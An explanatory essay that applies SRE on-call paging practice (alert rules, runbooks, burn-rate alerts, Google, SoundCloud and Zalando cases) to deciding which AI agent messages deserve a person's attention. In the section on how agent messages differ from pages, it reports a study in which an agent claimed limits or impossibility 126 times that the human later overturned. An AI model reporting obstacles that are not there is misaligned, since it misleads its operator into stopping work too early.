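# On-call paging practice in site reliability engineering and what it offers for messages from AI agents

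## What on-call engineers do and what agents send to people

In site reliability engineering (SRE), software engineers keep a large online service working and spend at least half their time on projects that automate that work or improve the service. Google developed this approach for products such as Search and Gmail. Services also fail at night and at weekends, so the engineers take turns being on call. During a shift, the on-call engineer has to respond within minutes when monitoring software detects a serious problem.

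Interruptions take people's time and attention, and SRE teams have spent years working out which problems justify them. People who delegate long tasks to AI agents now face a similar choice about the agents' messages. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending email. The agent's operator, the person who delegated the task, may be asleep or busy when the agent sends a question or a report.

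Much of the published thinking on paging goes back to Rob Ewaschuk's essay *My Philosophy on Alerting*, which sets out the views he formed in seven years on call. Readers were discussing the essay online by mid-2014, and it became the basis of *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. In 2018 Google added *The Site Reliability Workbook*, with worked examples and cases from other companies. Ewaschuk called his rules "aspirational" and knew of no team that followed them perfectly.

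### From a failure to a repair

A sample page in Ewaschuk's essay lets us follow one failure from beginning to end. Suppose a web service keeps its user accounts in a database split into pieces, called shards, and one shard stops responding. Web servers that need an account from that shard cannot finish their work. They return a status code in the 500s, meaning the server failed, and the visitor sees an error message.

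Monitoring software already counts such responses. Google recommends four measurements for any service that faces users: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the service is). Ewaschuk prefers to take them at the load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming requests over the servers, because measurements there are close to what visitors experience. For example, the load balancer can still count errors when a server has crashed and cannot record them itself.

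An alert rule is a condition that engineers write in advance, for example that more than 5% of responses have failed over the last three minutes. When the condition holds, the monitoring system notifies a person by sending an alert. Ewaschuk's sample alert reports a symptom, meaning a problem that users experience: 10.7% of responses over three minutes were server errors. Below the symptom, it lists three other rules firing at the same time. One of them shows a cause, meaning an internal fault behind the symptom, which here is that a shard of the user database is down. Ewaschuk would not wake anyone for the database rule alone, since a database server can go down without harming any user. But when it is listed below the symptom, the engineer can read it at a glance and see the likely fault.

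Visitors are getting errors now, so this alert goes out as a page, which is meant to get a specific person's attention at once. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, another chapter of the 2016 book, the company can deliver pages by email, text message, automated phone call or app, across several devices. The engineer acknowledges the page, usually by pressing a button, to show that she has seen it and taken ownership of the problem, which may still be far from fixed. If nobody acknowledges the page, the paging system typically tries the next person on a list.

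Google's teams typically allow 5 minutes for a response on user-facing systems and 30 minutes on less urgent ones. These times depend on the service level objective (SLO), a target for the share of good results over a period. For example, a target of 99.99% availability allows roughly 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. If the on-call engineer needs half an hour to reach a laptop, a single outage could exceed that limit.

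Once the engineer is at the laptop, she checks that the problem is real and judges how bad it is. Then she tries to stop the harm, perhaps by switching to a copy of the failed shard. She can find out why the shard failed after visitors are able to log in again. After a significant outage, the team writes a postmortem, in which they set out a timeline of events and look for lessons without blaming individuals.

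The on-call engineer can consult a runbook, a short guide to handling a particular alert. Ewaschuk wants an entry for each alert or family of alerts. The best entries he has seen contain only a few notes on what the alert means and what is currently interesting about it, such as a recent run of power failures in one vendor's equipment. He usually considers a long flow chart a bad sign, because the team may be documenting faults it could fix.

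### The shift, and where alerts go

The engineer who receives pages first is the primary. Many Google teams also have a secondary, whose job varies. In one team, the secondary gets the pages the primary misses; in another, the primary handles only pages and the secondary does all the less urgent production work. Two related teams can also act as each other's secondary. The developers who wrote the service usually have their own round-the-clock rotation, so an on-call engineer who is stuck can reach someone who knows the code at any hour.

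Most of what monitoring finds should never reach a pager. Google's teams reserve pages for urgent problems that a person can act on, and send the rest to a ticket or a dashboard. A ticket is an alert filed in a tracked queue for someone to handle during working hours. A dashboard is a web page of current measurements that people check when they need to, and it sends no notifications.

Ewaschuk uses the example of a quota, such as a storage limit, to show when to page someone and when to file a ticket. He would page someone if the service has used more than 80% of its quota and will run out within four hours at the current rate of growth. If it has used more than 90% but has up to four days left, a ticket is enough. The second case is less urgent, even though more of the quota is used, because there is more time to act.

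Tickets work only if somebody has the job of going through them. Ewaschuk warns against sending alerts only to a mailing list or chat channel, because people soon learn to ignore alerts sent there. Google's SRE teams also avoid depending on someone to "stare at a screen to watch for problems", which limits how they can use dashboards.

### How an agent works unattended

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the loop that most agents run. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and picks an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and then the model picks again. The loop pauses when the work is finished or when the agent needs something from a person. In a coding tool, a turn runs from the operator's prompt to that pause.

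Prakash's running example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three more weeks for the goods. Computers restart and connections fail in that time, so the software uses a technique called durable execution, which records the result of every step that touches the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again, skips the steps it has completed, and rebuilds its state from the record, so the agent can wait days for an answer without losing its progress.

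Coding agents used to stop much more often because they asked permission for individual commands. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

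Anything an agent sends its operator is an agent message. Five kinds cover most of them:

- A question asks for information or a choice. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, imagines an agent that needs to know whether "the customer" means the account owner or the person who filed the ticket.
- A request for approval names an action and waits for permission. Prakash's purchasing agent sends one to the procurement manager about the supplier's price.
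- A warning reports that something has gone wrong or needs attention soon. The uses listed in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) include agents that watch an inbox and alert their operators to urgent business messages.
- A progress report describes unfinished work. The purchasing agent could send one after placing the order, with three weeks of waiting still ahead.
- A completion report presents finished work. Vorwerck tells of an engineer at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m., and in the morning he had three pull requests (proposed code changes) to review.

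Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve prompts without reviewing each one.

### How long agents run and how often they ask

The best public data come from coding agents. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns were growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn was about 20 seconds and the 99.9th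 percentile was 55 minutes.

The two sources disagree on how often the agent asks for clarification. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it somewhat more often, and they pushed back on the result after roughly 46% of prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Developers who volunteer their logs are early adopters and may work differently from the average customer, which could account for part of the gap. Neither result can safely be applied to agents outside software.

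Tasks are also getting larger. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, gave it at least one task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. The agent may finish such a task much sooner.

Several agents can keep a person busy even if each one seldom asks for anything. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured Codex use inside OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits. On June 11, 2026, the median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, or roughly three agents running around the clock. Nearly 29% of staff ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. Such heavy use is still limited to a minority. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never ran two agents at the same time.

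Agents also give people a lot to read. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn across some 400,000 sessions. On a software vendor's blog, Fortin summarizes a later study of Anthropic's own workforce, in which interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to answer. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared the job to minding small children, who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. On-call teams would recognize that complaint as a problem of severity, their label for how much harm a problem does.

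### How agent messages differ from pages

Paging practice developed around monitoring software, and some of it may not suit messages from agents. When an agent stops, it often needs a decision. In Anthropic's classification of why Claude Code stops, 35% of stops are to present a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to seek approval or confirmation, a total of 59%. Most of the others are to gather diagnostic information or ask for missing passwords and access. A page about failed requests reports a fault and leaves the engineer to work out what to do. Acknowledging the page helps because it tells colleagues that somebody is working on the problem. But an acknowledgement doesn't help an agent that has asked which of two designs to build. If the agent cannot continue without the choice, it stays idle until somebody answers.

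The agent also writes the message, usually about its own work. Engineers set alert thresholds before anything breaks, and the load balancer counts errors independently of the failing servers. An agent has no such separation. It must choose when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, 2026), and it then describes the situation in its own words.

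Those descriptions can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) documents a project in which an agent tuned small programs for graphics chips under human direction. In its messages, the agent claimed 126 times that there was a limit or that something was impossible. Of the 35 structured questions it asked the human, 24 included an option to accept the current state or stop. Yet every large jump in performance came after the human asked a question that rejected a claimed limit or directed the agent to a different part of the system. This is only one project, but an operator who had believed the agent's reports would have stopped too early.

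Finally, the operator may have nobody to take over. If a primary on-call engineer misses a page, it goes to the secondary. But many operators work alone with their agents, and even those with colleagues may be the only ones who know what they asked for and why. Mirsky and colleagues point out that escalation is ineffective if the person who receives the problem lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it. An on-call team shares one service and its runbooks, whereas the purpose of an agent's task may be recorded only in a single conversation. If the Nuro engineer's agent had needed an answer at midnight, the question would probably have waited until he woke up.

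## Google's Bigtable and Gmail teams: which problems deserve a page

Google's Bigtable team and its early Gmail team each once received so many alerts that the alerts stopped helping. Bigtable is a database in which other Google services store their data. Google describes both cases in the monitoring chapter of its 2016 book, and they show what Ewaschuk's rules for paging are meant to prevent.

### Bigtable: an average that a few slow requests controlled

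The Bigtable team had an SLO for speed, based on the mean response time for an artificial, well-behaved client. Monitoring software sent emails as the mean approached the limit and pages once it went over.

The mean was a poor guide because the slowest 5% of requests were often much slower than the rest. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests take 20 milliseconds and the other five take 1,000. The mean is 69 milliseconds, more than three times as long as a typical request takes. If the five slow requests take twice as long, the mean rises to 119 milliseconds, although the other 95 are no slower.

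Both kinds of alert fired constantly. Engineers spent much of their time looking for the few alerts they could act on, and often missed the problems that affected users. Many pages came from faults the team already understood, and engineers either answered them with a routine step or ignored them.

The team worked hard on Bigtable's performance, switched off the email alerts, and temporarily eased the SLO to cover 75th-percentile latency, the time within which three-quarters of requests finish. In the example above, that latency stays at 20 milliseconds however slow the worst five requests become. Engineers were no longer up all night with pages, so they had time to fix the underlying faults, and Google believes the service improved faster as a result.

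With the easier target, a quarter of requests could become very slow without paging anyone. That is tolerable for a while if the team is already working on the slow requests. Google gives no figures for pages or slow requests before and after the change, so it's hard to tell how much the slow requests affected users in the meantime.

### Gmail: a page with the same answer every time

Early Gmail ran on Workqueue, a system Google had built to process pieces of its search index in batches. Engineers adapted it to run programs continuously, but bugs in its scheduler, the part that assigns tasks to machines, were hard to fix. An alert fired whenever the scheduler dropped a task. Gmail had many thousands of tasks, each serving a fraction of a percent of its users.

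The Gmail team built a tool that limited the harm by nudging the scheduler. Engineers then discussed whether to automate the whole loop, from detecting a dropped task to nudging the scheduler, as a stopgap. Some feared that a working stopgap would delay a lasting fix.

Google considers that fear credible because patches do pile up, but it also regards a page with a rote response as a red flag. If a team refuses to automate the response, Google concludes that the team doesn't trust itself to fix the cause later. It wants managers to protect time for the real fix even after the pages stop. Google doesn't report how the Gmail team's argument ended.

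### Ewaschuk's tests

Ewaschuk wants every page to be urgent, important, actionable and real. A page is urgent if the response can't wait until morning, and important if users are suffering or soon will be. It is actionable if the engineer can do more than note that "this paged again". It is real if the problem exists, so a paging rule should exclude servers that carry only test traffic. He also wants the response to require intelligence, because a script can handle anything that doesn't.

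Bigtable's pages were real in that the mean had passed its limit, but many were neither urgent nor actionable. The Gmail team could act on its pages, but the response required no thought.

Stack Exchange, which runs question-and-answer websites, adopted a similar rule in 2011: "Every alert requires action." But it counted acknowledging an alert as an action if someone was already dealing with the problem. Many of Bigtable's pages would have met that looser standard.

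Ewaschuk also sets a threshold for accuracy, his term for roughly what this field calls precision, or the share of alerts that mattered. He considers an alert broken if it is right less than half the time and worth a closer look if it is wrong 10% of the time, but he offers no data for either number. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found false alarm rates of 11.0% for Microsoft's generative AI services and 3.8% for its other cloud services. Such averages can hide bad cases. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied more than 300 Microsoft services and counted a monitor as non-actionable if engineers investigated less than 10% of the incidents it raised. Most services did well, but at a few, more than half of the monitors needed changing or retiring.

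The 50% mark may be too lenient for people who are busy with something else. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone while watching for system failures. During busy stretches, pilots without alerts detected 92% of the failures, while pilots whose alerts were prone to false alarms detected only 42%, even though most of those alerts were real. These pilots took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts. The groups were small, and the pilots knew in advance that false alarms were likely. Still, an operator doing other work while several agents run is in much the same position as those pilots.

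Precision also doesn't count failures that never raise an alert. Ganatra and colleagues examined incidents that Microsoft's monitors had missed or caught late. In over 40% of them, no relevant monitor existed, and in about 30%, the monitor had faulty logic or lacked the data it needed. A team that deletes alerts will miss more failures unless it also broadens the remaining rules to cover more kinds of failure.

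### Why a symptom rule catches more

The failed database from the sample page illustrates Ewaschuk's argument for symptom rules. Suppose a team writes a rule that pages someone whenever a database server stops responding.

1. Visitors can get errors for many other reasons, such as a broken network link, overloaded processors or a fault nobody has thought of. The database rule misses all of these, so the team also needs a rule that counts the errors themselves.
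2. The error rule fires when the database fails too. The team now gets two pages for one failure, and must either tune both rules or write a third that mutes one of them. Google has had little success with complicated rules of that kind, because its infrastructure keeps changing.
3. The database rule also pages someone when no user is affected, for example because engineers are retiring the server or requests have switched automatically to another copy.

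The error rule alone therefore has better recall than the database rule, and usually better precision.

Rabenstein (2016), in *Alerting for Distributed Systems*, recalls a day when all of SoundCloud, a music streaming site, was down and only one page fired. The postmortem included a complaint that such a bad outage should have set off more, but by Ewaschuk's reasoning one page was the right number, since it was enough to get an engineer to a laptop.

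Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on which team's users you consider. Slow database reads are a symptom for the engineers who run the database but a cause for those who run the website on top of it. Each team can page on what its own users experience.

Causes are still useful once an engineer is awake, so the sample page lists them below the symptom. For every cause rule, Ewaschuk checks that some other rule catches the symptom. He then lists every cause rule that is firing, whether or not it seems related. Two of the three on his sample page had little to do with the errors. They reported that a cleanup process and a search index had fallen behind, which would have mattered if the page had been about a full disk or stale results. With this arrangement, a badly tuned cause rule adds a line to read instead of waking the engineer, and the team can remove it if it keeps appearing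 for no reason.

### When the symptom comes too late

Some problems cause no symptoms until it is too late to prevent harm. The quota that will run out in four hours is one example, and Google treats the loss of a service's last spare server the same way. Rabenstein recommends basing alerts on the trend. A rule that fires when a disk is 85% full will page someone about a disk that has stayed at that level for months, and may give little warning about one that is filling quickly.

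Ewaschuk allows other exceptions. If a service normally fails 0.01% of requests, a fault that breaks another 0.001% will be too small to notice in the overall failure rate, and the team may have to alert on the cause. A load balancer may also mix requests that should be fast, such as browsing a shop, with ones people expect to be slow, such as checking a credit card. Prometheus' *Alerting*, a guide published with a widely used open-source monitoring system, adds an exception for failures that users never see but that cost the company a lot of money.

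Before a 2021 outage at Google, the underlying problem produced no symptoms for weeks. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes software that reduces the quotas of services that don't use them fully. It received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but the software sent no notification of the pending cut, which caused a significant outage when it took effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call the waiting period a hazard state, in which nothing has failed yet but the system is set up for a loss. A rule based on user errors would not have paged anyone during that time.

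Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, object to the whole division into symptoms and causes. They think it makes engineers worry about which side of the line an alert falls on, when they should be asking whether the alert meets a need. They sort alerts by how close the danger is:

- Reactive alerts mean that the service's goals are in immediate danger.
- Proactive alerts mean that trouble is on the way, for example that storage will be full in a week.
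- Investigative alerts mean that something is odd, such as a program that restarts now and then without affecting anyone.

A team should get its reactive alerts right before adding other kinds. If it has too many alerts, it should turn off the investigative ones first. If more than one or two of its last ten postmortems involved problems the reactive alerts missed, it should fix those alerts rather than add more of the other kinds.

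The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Ewaschuk accepts pages for imminent problems, and Davidovič and Beyer suggest that investigative alerts might fire only in business hours. They disagree mainly about alerts that turn out to be harmless. If people keep reporting that they found nothing wrong, Ewaschuk wants the page removed or demoted. Davidovič and Beyer reply that an alert exists because software couldn't decide what to do, so a person may properly look and decide to do nothing. Ewaschuk's view seems right for a page at 3 a.m., but Davidovič and Beyer's fits an agent's request for approval better, because "yes, go ahead" can be a useful answer. Davidovič and Beyer also admit that most alerting setups rest on opinion rather than analysis of what works.

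Grafana's *Alerting best practices*, from the maker of a popular dashboard tool, recommends treating signals about machines as early warnings that don't page anyone. It raises their priority as evidence builds up, for example when slow responses coincide with a rising error rate. It suggests a dedicated chat channel as one place for the early warnings, but Ewaschuk expects people to ignore them there.

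### GitLab's procedure for deleting alerts

These principles don't tell a tired engineer what to do with a useless page. GitLab's *An impatient SRE's guide to deleting alerts* does. GitLab runs a platform for storing and building code, and its guide asks five questions in order:

1. Is the problem already known? Silence the alert and link it to the issue that tracks the fix, or it will probably page the next shift as well.
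2. Is the problem building slowly, like a filling disk or a security certificate that will soon expire? Have the software open an issue instead of paging, and deal with it in a day or two.
3. Does the alert point to something that doesn't affect users, or to a service that GitLab doesn't control? Delete it.
4. Is the alert too noisy? Adjust the threshold. On a part of the site with little traffic, one user's errors may be enough to set it off.
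5. Is there a problem in production that is hurting users and needs attention now? Investigate, and stop the harm before looking for lasting improvements.

Many of Bigtable's pages would have failed the first question. Gmail's are harder to classify, because none of the questions covers whether the response is always the same. The guide mentions automation only for problems that build slowly. Paging engineers only after the scheduler had dropped many tasks would have helped, but they would still have been doing work that a script could do.

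### Eight messages from agents

A task delegated to an agent is more like a batch job, a program that runs and then stops, than like a website. Prometheus's documentation recommends paging someone when a batch job hasn't succeeded recently enough and users will notice. The time allowed since the last success should be long enough for at least two full runs, because a single failure shouldn't need a person. If a job runs every four hours and takes one hour, 10 hours is reasonable. By the same logic, an agent that can try again and still finish on time has no reason to report a failed attempt. But a one-off task has no schedule to base a limit on, so the operator has to give the agent a deadline.

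Suppose the owner of an online shop leaves several agents working on a Wednesday night and sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The table sorts eight invented messages from those agents. A digest is a single summary at breakfast, similar to the daily report that Ewaschuk suggests for less urgent alerts. Messages that aren't sent to the owner stay in a log.

| Message | Destination | Reason |
|---|---|---|
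| 1:10 a.m. "The checkout page I updated rejects every card, and I don't have permission to restore the old one." | Page | Customers can't buy anything, and only the owner can grant access. |
| 3:00 a.m. "The catalogue is due at the printer at 8:00 and won't be ready until noon. If I drop the wholesale pages by 5:00, it will be on time." | Page | The result will be late, and the choice can't wait until 7:00. |
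| 2:15 a.m. "Should Saturday's discount cover gift cards? I can't set up the sale until I know." | Ticket | Only the owner can decide, but there are two days left. |
| 2:30 a.m. "May I permanently delete 4,000 customer records that look like duplicates?" | Ticket | A mistake would be serious, but waiting harms nobody. |
| 4:00 a.m. "I have compared prices from 60 of the 100 suppliers." | Digest | There is nothing to do. |
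| 5:30 a.m. "I have filed last month's invoices." | Digest | The work is finished, and nothing depends on it tonight. |
| 1:40 a.m. "The image converter crashed. I restarted it, and it is working." | Nowhere | The agent has dealt with the fault, and no result is late. |
| 12:20 a.m. "May I run the tests again?" | Nowhere | The answer is always yes, so the owner should give standing permission. |

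The term "symptom" fits the checkout page and the catalogue well. In both cases the result is wrong or late, and the owner can ask to be paged about that without predicting every fault that might cause it. The message can also include causes, as Ewaschuk's sample page does. If the image converter had kept crashing and delayed the catalogue, the crash would belong on a line below the report that the catalogue was late.

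The question about gift cards doesn't fit the distinction between symptoms and causes, because nothing has broken and nothing is late yet. Anthropic distinguishes gaps in a plan that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent "that only the user can settle". Such questions are common. Choices between approaches and vague requests cause almost half of Claude Code's stops in Anthropic's data, although the agent could perhaps have settled some of them itself.

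The useful test for these questions is how much harm a delay would do. The gift card question belongs in a ticket on Wednesday night, but late on Friday, with the sale about to begin, the same question would justify a page. Ewaschuk's quota rules are based on the same test.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contrasts moving a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. If the shop's agent could archive the duplicate records instead of deleting them, it might not need to ask. As with Gmail's scheduler, changing the system can be better than answering the agent faster.

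### Measuring whether an agent's questions are worth asking

The 50% rule needs some adjustment to apply to questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with hidden blockers, such as missing or contradictory information, that emerge only during the work. It scores them on precision, the share of their questions that concern a real blocker, and recall, the share of blockers they ask about. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks 20 questions and finds all five has a precision of 25%, a recall of 100% and a score of 0.40. An agent that asks four questions, each about a different blocker, scores 0.89 despite missing the fifth.

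Requests for approval are harder to score. If a request counts as accurate only when the person refuses it, the approval rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code make its permission prompts 3% accurate and its plans 39% accurate. Both would be broken by Ewaschuk's standard. That definition is too strict for plans, because reading a plan and agreeing with it is worthwhile in the way Davidovič and Beyer describe. It seems fairer for routine commands, where the operator nearly always gives the same reply and learns little from the request.

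An agent that chooses when to ask may also choose badly. Pochampally gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All ten stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models were also given explicit rules, and they followed them almost perfectly. An operator would therefore probably do better to write down deadlines and standing permissions than to tell an agent to use its judgment about interruptions. Each operator would have to write their own rules, because people disagree about when an agent should ask. The three people who labeled Pochampally's scenarios were unanimous on only about half of them.

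## Google's burn-rate alerts: how fast users are being harmed

A rule that counts failed requests needs a threshold. A threshold of 1% of requests over ten minutes will wake engineers for faults that have already gone away. If the threshold is 20%, a fault that breaks one request in ten can continue all night without paging anyone. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the 2018 workbook, calculates the threshold from the service's SLO. Its running example is a service that targets 99.9% good responses over 30 days.

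### Error budgets and burn rates

The error budget is the share of requests that the SLO allows to fail. The burn rate is the actual failure rate divided by that share.

- error budget = 1 − SLO
- burn rate = failure rate ÷ error budget
- time until the budget is gone = SLO period ÷ burn rate
- share of the budget spent = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ SLO period

With a 99.9% target the budget is 0.1%, so a service that handles 10 million requests in 30 days may fail 10,000 of them. If exactly 0.1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1 and the budget runs out at the end of the period. If 1% fail, the burn rate is 10 and the budget lasts three days. In a total outage the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts 43 minutes. The three-day and 43-minute figures assume steady traffic. An hour of failures at 4 a.m. usually consumes less of the budget, because fewer people are using the service.

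Google judges an alert rule by its precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Detection time is how long the rule takes to fire. Reset time is how long it keeps firing after the problem ends, which matters because an alert that is still firing can't page anyone about a second failure.

### Six rules

The chapter tries six rules in turn on the example service.

1. Alert when at least 0.1% of requests have failed over the last ten minutes. This detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but ten minutes at 0.1% spends only 0.02% of the month's budget. In the extreme case, a team could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its SLO.
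2. Lengthen the window to 36 hours, which is 5% of the period, so that a fault must spend 5% of the budget before the alert fires. A total outage still takes only 2 minutes and 10 seconds to detect. But the 36-hour average then stays above 0.1% long after the repair, and the alert fires for the next 36 hours.
3. Measure over one minute, but wait until the rate has stayed above 0.1% for an hour. A total outage now takes as long to detect as a fault in 0.2% of requests, and by then it has spent 140% of the budget. A brief recovery also restarts the clock. Even with a wait of only ten minutes, a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten never sets off the alert. Nine such spikes would use up the month's budget.
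4. Alert on the burn rate over one hour. Spending 5% of a 720-hour budget in one hour takes a burn rate of 36, so the alert fires when 3.6% of requests fail. But a burn rate of 35 never sets it off, and uses up the budget in 20.5 hours. The reset time is still 58 minutes.
5. Use several burn rates, with pages for fast ones and a ticket for a slow one. A burn rate of 35 now pages someone after 25 minutes. However, the slow rule needs a three-day window, so it resets even later, and a bad outage sets off every rule unless the team adds logic to prevent that.
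6. Give each rule a second, shorter window, and alert only if the burn rate is above the threshold in both. The long window shows that the harm is substantial, and the short one shows that it is still going on.

Google recommends the sixth rule and makes the short window one-twelfth of the long one. These are its settings for a 30-day target:

| Notification | Burn rate above | Long window | Short window | Budget spent when it fires |
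|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% |
| Page | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% |
| Ticket | 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% |
| Ticket | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% |

The threshold of 3 appears in Google's sample code but not in its summary of recommended settings. With steady traffic it is redundant, because a burn rate that averages 3 over one day must average at least 1 over three days, which is the threshold for the three-day rule. It does matter in *Burn Rate Alerts*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, which recommends thresholds of 14.4, 6 and 3. The guide has no three-day rule because Datadog's longest window is 48 hours, so a steady burn rate of 2 would use up the whole budget in 15 days without alerting anyone.

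### One outage, minute by minute

Suppose the failed database shard starts breaking 10% of requests at 2:00 a.m. on a service that had no errors before. The burn rate is 100, so the month's budget would be gone by 9:12 a.m. The page with a threshold of 14.4 fires when more than 1.44% of requests have failed in both windows.

- By 2:01, the five-minute average has passed 1.44%.
- Just before 2:09, the one-hour average passes it too, and the page goes out. The outage has spent 2% of the budget.
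- At 2:20, the engineer switches to a copy of the shard and the errors stop. The outage has cost 4.6% of the budget. Two minutes later, it would have set off the six-hour page as well.
- At 2:24, the five-minute average falls below 1.44% and the alert stops. On the one-hour window alone, it would have continued until 3:11.

The response depends on how fast users are being harmed. A total outage pages someone after 52 seconds. If 1% of requests fail, the page comes after 3.6 hours, with almost three days of budget left. If 0.2% fail, the team gets a ticket after a day and a half. If 0.05% fail, no alert is sent, because the service will still meet its target.

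The method doesn't work for very strict targets. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's error budget in 26 seconds, before a page can reach anyone. Google's answer is to release changes to a small share of users first. A change that breaks everything for 1% of users would take 43 minutes to use up the same budget.

### SoundCloud and Zalando

Rabenstein used Google's chapter to set up alerts at SoundCloud, according to Grafana Labs. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* explains that the company counts failures at its load balancers and sets a target for each service, but uses the same four burn rates and pairs of windows for every service. The alert goes to the team that owns the failing service.

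SoundCloud departed from Google's advice by adding a short wait before each alert, from two minutes for the fastest page to an hour for the tickets. Without the wait, a brief burst of errors just after a service starts could set off all four alerts at once, because every window contains only the first moments of traffic. The wait means that a total outage pages someone after about three minutes instead of 52 seconds. This delay seems acceptable, since an engineer may take five minutes to respond.

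SoundCloud also runs probes, programs that imitate a listener, to check whether it met its availability goals, but it doesn't use them to page anyone. Probes send too few requests to detect a low failure rate quickly, and their test track may play perfectly while a song that has just gone viral doesn't. SoundCloud says the new alerts were a great success, but it doesn't report how many pages its engineers got before and after the change.

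Zalando, an online fashion store, started with a rule close to the first of Google's six. It sets targets for customer actions such as placing an order, and its software traces failed requests and pages the team closest to the fault. Alves (2021), in *Tracing SRE's journey in Zalando*, recalls that the software at first paged someone whenever the failure rate exceeded the target. Short spikes triggered pages, so engineers went back to writing conditions by hand, based on the time of day, traffic volume and the length of the failure. After Zalando switched to burn rates with paired windows, the software could calculate every threshold from the target.

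Some teams kept their old alerts anyway, so Zalando's SRE department tested the approach on its own systems for three months. *Operation-Based SLOs* (Alves, 2022) reports that the share of false alerts fell from 56% to zero. The number of alerts fell from two a day to 0.14, or about one a week, and the department didn't miss any relevant incident that affected users. But it also switched off more than 30 older alerts during the trial, many of them based on causes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to burn-rate alerts. The false-alert rate of zero is also based on very few alerts.

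The on-call engineers complained that their shifts had become too calm and that they might get out of practice. The department now holds regular practice sessions.

### An agent that does 20 tasks a day

Error budgets for agents already exist. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, includes an example in which a customer support agent must get 99.5% of its tasks right over 30 days. The package raises an alert at a burn rate of 2 and pages someone at a burn rate of 10, when 5% of tasks are failing. That could work for an agent with thousands of customers, but many agents do far fewer tasks.

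Google describes the same problem in small services. At 10 requests an hour, a service with a 99.9% target may fail only seven requests in 30 days. One failure spends 13.9% of the budget. It also makes the failure rate for that hour 10%, a burn rate of 100, so it pages someone immediately. (Google's text gives 1,000, which is correct for a shorter window containing only the failed request.)

Now take an agent that does 20 tasks a day, spread evenly around the clock, with a 99% target. It does 600 tasks in 30 days and may fail six, so each failure spends about 17% of the budget. A single failure is enough to exceed every one of Google's thresholds:

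| Long window | Tasks in the window | Burn rate after one failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 100 | 14.4 |
| 6 hours | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 days | 60 | 1.7 | 1 |

An agent that exactly met its target would therefore page its operator six times a month. The short windows don't help much either, because most five-minute periods contain no finished task and so can't show whether the agent is still failing. The example in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the same package, measures the burn rate over the last hour and sets no minimum number of tasks. For an agent this slow, each failure would set off the example's critical alert.

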